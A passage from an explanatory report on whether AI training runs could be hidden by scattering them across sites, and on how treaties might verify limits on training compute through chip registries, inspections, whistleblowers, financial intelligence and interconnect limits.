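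Parshall expects each small site in a scattered run to need a technician about once a year, so one or two people could maintain 130 sites. But every business that housed a site would have to know something about it, and electricians and internet installers might notice unusual equipment. A run with hundreds of sites therefore needs hundreds of people to keep quiet, even if the company running it is small.

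### Criminal groups and volunteers

There seems to be no study of whether a criminal or extremist group could secretly train a large model. Illegal cryptocurrency miners in Malaysia have kept thousands of scattered machines running, but a training run would also need skilled engineers.

Such a group would also have little reason to do it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A group that wanted to misuse AI could download a published model, or try to steal a better one, for far less than training its own would cost. Limits on training runs can reduce how many dangerous models such a group can get, but they do little once a dangerous model has leaked.

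Volunteers, by contrast, have a motive to publicize their runs. Kryś and colleagues describe their aim as building collectively owned models that can rival those of the big companies, and they need publicity to do that. If a treaty made it illegal to take part, a network would have to recruit openly or stop growing. Enforcement would then depend on whether the governments concerned were willing to act against the network.

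### Why a state is different

A government can order its electricity companies and internet providers to help find a private developer who is hiding a training run, then send the police to the address. If the government itself is hiding the run, it can order the same companies and police to help conceal it from treaty verifiers.

Parshall limits the conclusions about power monitoring to "the domestic case", where inspectors can trust the meter readings. Even if the host country handed its readings to a foreign verifier, the verifier would struggle to tell whether any were missing or false. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that without the host's cooperation, a verifier might have to get grid data through espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can also bar foreign aircraft from its airspace, which would leave the verifier with satellites.

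A state would probably scatter a run differently from a private developer. A developer has a reason to keep each site very small, because its own electricity company might notice a larger one. A state mostly has to hide the run from foreigners, so it could use fewer, larger sites, which would waste less computing and need fewer staff. Rahman's prices for very small sites therefore probably overstate a state's costs.

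A state might not need the public grid to power a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some aircraft carriers' nuclear reactors can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, imagines a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the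 world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

Those percentages would amount to 30,000 to 420,000 of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents that existed in mid-2026. The lower figure is enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days, and the upper one could train nearly three models the size of Grok 4 in the same time. The estimate assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

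States can also ask far more people to keep a secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Soviet agents still penetrated it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* recounts. A leak to a rival government may be enough to expose a treaty violation, even if the public never hears of it.

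A secret AI project would need far fewer people than that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much physical trace. Barnett thinks verifiers have one advantage because few researchers can advance the frontier. If a government recruited several of the best into a secret programme, their colleagues abroad might notice.

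### As capable models become cheaper to train

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which brings smaller actors into range. Estimates of the pace vary widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at roughly two to six times a year.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute required halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year. The safety report's range probably comes from the same study, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.
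- *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about six times a year, but uses three in its own cautious calculation.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds a median of around ten times a year. Its results range from two to 400, and it calls the method "quite unreliable".

Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 146,000 H100s running for 100 days. The table shows what training an equally capable model would take three years later. The first row uses Rahman's assumption of slower progress under a strict treaty.

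| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed in 2028 | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 43,000 |
| 2 times | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 18,000 |
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 6 times | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 680 |
| 10 times | 5 × 10²³ | 150 |

At three times a year, a developer could rent the 5,400 H100s for about $26 million at $2 an hour each. They would draw about 5.4 megawatts, which is too little for satellites to detect the site reliably, so the developer might not need to scatter the run.

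By then, the model's abilities would be three years out of date, and the largest companies would have moved on to better models. That lag matters if the worry is about who leads, but not if the worry is that a certain ability is dangerous in anyone's hands.

Smaller developers may not get the full benefit of this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. A developer with 150 chips would therefore probably fall short of the result in the last row, while one with thousands would come closer to it.

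Inspections also become less effective as the compute needed to train a given model falls. If that requirement falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years. In Parshall's figures, that drop cuts the number of sites from 298 to 15 and raises the number of inspections needed about eighteenfold.

A fixed legal threshold would also weaken over time. At the same pace, training a model like Grok 4 would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP about three and a half years after its release. Anyone could then legally train an equally capable model, with no need to hide the run. Barnett concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model. This is why MIRI's treaty would restrict research into better training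 methods as well as training itself.

### Has anyone tried?

No attempt to hide a scattered training run has been publicly documented. The nearest case involves hidden chips. In December 2025, The Information reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop its next model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the report relied on six people familiar with the matter.

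Two months later, a senior American official made a similar allegation in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but would not say how the government got its information. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions, according to Arab News.

If the allegation is true, DeepSeek concealed which chips it used, while the model's existence was public. The official also thought the chips were probably in one data centre in Inner Mongolia.

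The lack of other cases is weak evidence that hiding a run is difficult, because a successful attempt would not be public and the limits that would make hiding worthwhile exist only in draft treaties.

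## Verifying an international limit on training compute

A government will probably accept a limit on training runs only if it can check that its rivals comply. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into keeping known chips within the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. Distributing a run mainly makes hidden chips harder to find. It has little effect on the control of new chips, because a distributed run needs at least as many chips as a conventional one.

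### Known, new and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that every known chip is in a monitored building, where inspectors have access, tamper-proof cameras record activity, and instruments measure power and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun some of the declared work to check that they get the same result. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can switch them off. Because inspectors monitor each chip individually, a lower limit on training makes this regime more expensive but doesn't stop it from working.

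A developer could still split a run among several declared facilities, each doing a permitted amount of training. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the training at all of them, much as a regulator would with rentals from different cloud companies.

Inspectors would control new chips by following each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored facility. The treaty would forbid almost all transfers elsewhere and halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because such factories are too large and complicated. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and small thefts would matter more under a low compute limit.

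Good control of new chips makes the search for hidden ones much easier. A two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 4,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The world had roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and at the recent growth rate it would add about 48 million in a year. The run would have enough chips if one in 12,000 of the new ones were diverted. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 3 per cent of the world's stock into China by the end of 2025. A treaty would therefore need far tighter control than today's export rules provide.

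If new chips kept escaping, inspectors would have to repeat the search indefinitely, instead of doing it once when the treaty began.

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty cannot ignore existing chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Four thousand hidden H100s can do the same training however many monitored chips there are.

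### Moving chips into monitored facilities

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would move all large groups of chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only this one includes that step. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would be free to gather its own evidence about the other. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by combining supply records, mandatory declarations, electricity data, inspections and tips from insiders.

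Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Software checks over the internet would not be enough either, since an owner could decline to update the chips.

Consolidation would also spare inspectors from proving what a group of more than 16 H100-equivalents was computing, since any such group outside a monitored facility would be a violation.

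A state could also break the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors and using its monitored chips. A million H100s could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the chips shortens the warning time, but they think strong verification and willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. Everyone would at least know where those chips were, unlike those in a distributed run.

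### Registries and location checks

Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations. Governments could apply it to chips already sold, but an owner who intends to break the treaty has no reason to declare those chips. Rahman therefore favours a register backed by chips that can prove their location.

A chip that answers a trusted server within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from it. This shows that the chip hasn't been moved to another continent, but not which building it is in. The check is more useful for confirming that a chip is still in its declared facility, since inspectors can put a server close by. Rahman adds that if many chips stopped replying at once, the authorities would know that something was wrong.

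Another proposal would require each chip to hold a licence that expires unless the authority renews it. A hidden chip would then eventually stop working, even if nobody found it.

Manufacturers can add these mechanisms to chips already in use only if the chips have suitable firmware, so Rahman expects a gap for as long as today's chips remain useful. Newer training methods can also combine different kinds of chips, so an old, unregistered chip could contribute to a run that mostly uses newer ones.

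### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways, or "layers", to check compliance. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

- Security features inside the chips would keep records of what the chips did. Owners might have to replace existing chips that aren't secure enough.
- Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips.
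- Sensors would measure signs of activity such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. These could also go on existing chips.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage and protect staff who report violations.
- Interviews with staff might reveal inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies would use spies, intercepted communications and hacking.

According to the paper, any layer could verify an agreement by itself if it were complete, and several together would make up for each other's failures. The last three seem much more important for detecting distributed runs, though, because a tap or sensor can monitor a chip only after inspectors have found it, while an engineer may know about a secret site.

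The last three layers also need little new technology, so governments could start using them soon. The hardware layers need much more development, and until that is done, evaders could probably get around them, according to the paper. Its analysis covers the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, so its optimistic conclusions may not apply to a run on a few hundred.

How disruptive a treaty would be depends on the verification hardware available. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. But shutting declared data centres does not stop training in undeclared ones, and it makes hidden chips more valuable to whoever has them.

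The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more hopeful and argues that states could verify many agreements with existing means. This may well be true of agreements about how companies use large declared data centres. A low limit on training is harder to verify, because states must be confident that nobody has a few hundred chips somewhere else. By Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, the report's methods for finding hidden chips include satellites, aircraft, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and human intelligence. The first three are poor at detecting small sites, so the hopeful view depends heavily on people reporting them.

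### Informants, inspections and money

Rahman rated how well six measures would work against a distributed training run. The last column of the table shows whether each measure could apply to chips already in use, and is not part of Rahman's ratings.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Works on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Registry yes, location checks mostly no |
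| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Yes |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Yes |

Rahman doesn't recommend the last two measures. The "high" rating for a registry depends on location checks that most existing chips can't perform, so a registry introduced now would deserve a lower rating. That leaves whistleblower rewards as the only recommended measure that is both ready and highly rated, and this holds only against private groups.

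The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports and let them do so anonymously. Rahman wants a similar programme for unauthorised training runs. The size of the reward would depend on the penalty. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million, so an informant who received 10 to 30 per cent would get at most $100,000 to $300,000, which may not tempt a well-paid engineer to give up a career. A treaty would need either larger penalties or a separate fund to pay rewards.

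Informants are harder to rely on when a state runs the project, because they may be unable to leave the country or may believe in the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but lists the number and loyalty of the people involved as the main uncertainty.

Challenge inspections would let a verifier visit a suspected site at short notice. Rahman cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent, and gives a rate of 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. But 18 was the most that each side could carry out in a year under New START, and the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. They also took place at facilities that the two governments had declared to each other. The precedent shows that rivals will accept short-notice visits to known military bases, but it does not show that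 they would let foreign inspectors into any office or warehouse of the inspectors' choosing.

Eighteen visits a year would also be far too few for a random search, which by Parshall's estimate could need 1,200 or more. With good tips, 18 could be enough. If one tip in ten were correct, inspectors would have an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one site in 18 visits, but if only one in a hundred were correct, the chance would be about 17 per cent.

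Inspections also reveal things that have nothing to do with AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each measure that gives one side more assurance may expose the other's valuable secrets. A distributed run makes this worse, because inspectors would need access to a much wider range of buildings than a few large data centres. A state might therefore refuse a visit even if it is not cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear agreements do. That rule would discourage obstruction, but it would also put pressure on states to admit inspectors to places they have good reason to protect.

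Only two of the eight proposals include financial intelligence, even though Rahman considers it very well suited to scattered runs. Investigators would look for payments and purchases that don't fit an organisation's declared business, as they do when looking for money laundering. Rahman estimates that a hidden run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, would need $441 million of hardware, and expects spending of that size by a private company to be easy to detect. But investigators have spent years on Supermicro and Megaspeed, which suggests that quick detection may not be easy. Crossing the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only $1.6 million of hardware, which many ordinary companies could buy without attracting attention. A state can also hide its spending in a secret budget.

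### A limit on communication inside declared facilities

Most AI companies would want their declared data centres to keep serving customers during a pause in training. A treaty could allow this by letting chips communicate freely in small groups but limiting the data that passes between groups. Training requires the groups to exchange updates, while each group can run a finished model by itself.

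For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype in a project supervised by a MIRI researcher. They estimated that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, ordinary training needs each group to exchange roughly 100 gigabytes a second, while running the finished model needs about 1 megabyte a second.

The test system had two servers, each with two A100 chips. A small program on each server counted the data going in and out and sent the readings to a central database, which a verifier could check. The system would raise an alarm if traffic between the servers exceeded 1 megabyte a second, or if more than 2 gigabytes passed in an hour.

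| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Up to 700 kilobytes a second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

In the DiLoCo test, the servers trained an 8-billion-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But each exchange still produced a burst at least 150 times the limit, and the system detected it.

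The result is encouraging, but it covers only a basic version of DiLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the newer versions, which spread their traffic more evenly. They also did not test reinforcement learning or methods that adjust only a small part of a model, either of which might need much less communication than ordinary training. The system took readings every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts of traffic. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit, and image generation came close enough to it that a busier service might cause false alarms.

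The most serious weakness is that the monitoring program runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this version as trivial to deceive and see it mainly as a way to build confidence within one country. A treaty between rivals would need the limit to be built into hardware that both sides trusted.

A hard cap would be stronger than an alarm, because it would slow any exchange that needed more bandwidth. A cap of one megabyte (8 megabits) a second is less than a third of the 30 megabits a second that INTELLECT-1's sites needed on average. Even at 10 megabits a second, Rahman estimates that the hardware for a scattered run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $2.8 billion. That estimate assumes groups of 16 H100-equivalents. A cap around much larger groups would be less effective, because the developer would need fewer copies of the model and each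 group could do a lot of training by itself.

Whether a communication limit suits a treaty depends on what the treaty permits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips only run approved models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Scher and colleagues' draft permits monitored runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so a communication limit could cover only the facilities that did no training. It would have no effect on undeclared sites.

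### Proposals to slow AI development

Interest in verification grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan for "pacing" AI, or slowing progress enough for safety work to keep up.

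*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. The first is to have independent evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as its staff, which Amodei considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require them.

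Evaluators working inside a large company could learn from its employees that it was secretly spreading a training run across sites. They would not help detect a run by a developer that had never let them in.

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed proposal, in which companies would regularly publish how they use their computing power and independent auditors would check the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it would work:

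1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what kind of chip.
2. It sorts the jobs by purpose, such as serving customers, safety research or making its models more capable, and estimates how many chips were idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of projects that it says did not improve its models' abilities.
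4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing to make its models more capable. They propose capping that share at 15 per cent. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting, such as MIRI's treaty.

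Dean and Larsen don't think the basic auditing method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think auditors could use extra measures to limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. An error of that size would matter little for a cap on a company's overall research, but it would matter a great deal for a limit on individual training runs, because it could hide an entire run. Six per cent of the 550,000 H100-equivalents that xAI owned at the end of 2025 is 33,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months.

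Undeclared chips also limit what disclosure can achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors have to verify both that the computing they can see is doing what the company claims and that the company has no other computing. Lifland regards disclosure as necessary for almost any proposal to slow AI, including those that mainly require safeguards, because a company could ignore the safeguards on chips that nobody was checking. Dean and Larsen likewise list computing outside the company among the loopholes that worry them most.

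Disclosure could still narrow the search. If every large company published an audited total of its chips, regulators could subtract those totals from the sellers' records and concentrate on what remained. They would still have a lot of computing capacity to account for, because smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data.

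### How much hidden computing could a treaty tolerate?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

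For AI, it is at least possible to calculate how many hidden chips would be enough for a violation. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year. The table applies this figure to the limits above which the proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would ban training.

| Ban on runs above | Proposals | H100s for a one-year run | H100s for a two-year run |
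|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | 80 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | One other | 800 | 400 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Two others | 80,000 | 40,000 |

No verifier could be confident that nobody in the world was hiding 40 H100s, which is about one in every 750,000 H100-equivalents. Ruling out 40,000 is more realistic but still uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling on untraceable chips is a million, and the estimate of what China could divert before a deal ranged from 30,000 to 420,000.

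A low limit can be useful even if inspectors can't detect every small violation, because it leaves a margin for error. Suppose the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP. A state that secretly completed a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have broken the treaty without creating the danger. Inspectors would mainly need to rule out about 4,000 hidden H100s running for two years, or 8,000 running for one. That would be difficult but not hopeless, especially if the chips have to be spread over hundreds of sites.

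The margin would shrink if training methods kept improving. If their efficiency tripled each year, training the same model would take only about 440 H100s after two years.

Governments would also need time to respond. Daley suggests that they agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers only detection. Scher and colleagues would try diplomacy and sanctions first, then disrupt the project if those failed. But 30,000 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days, and sanctions rarely work that fast. Verifiers would have to find most of the chips before training began, or governments would have to be ready to act within weeks of the first good evidence.
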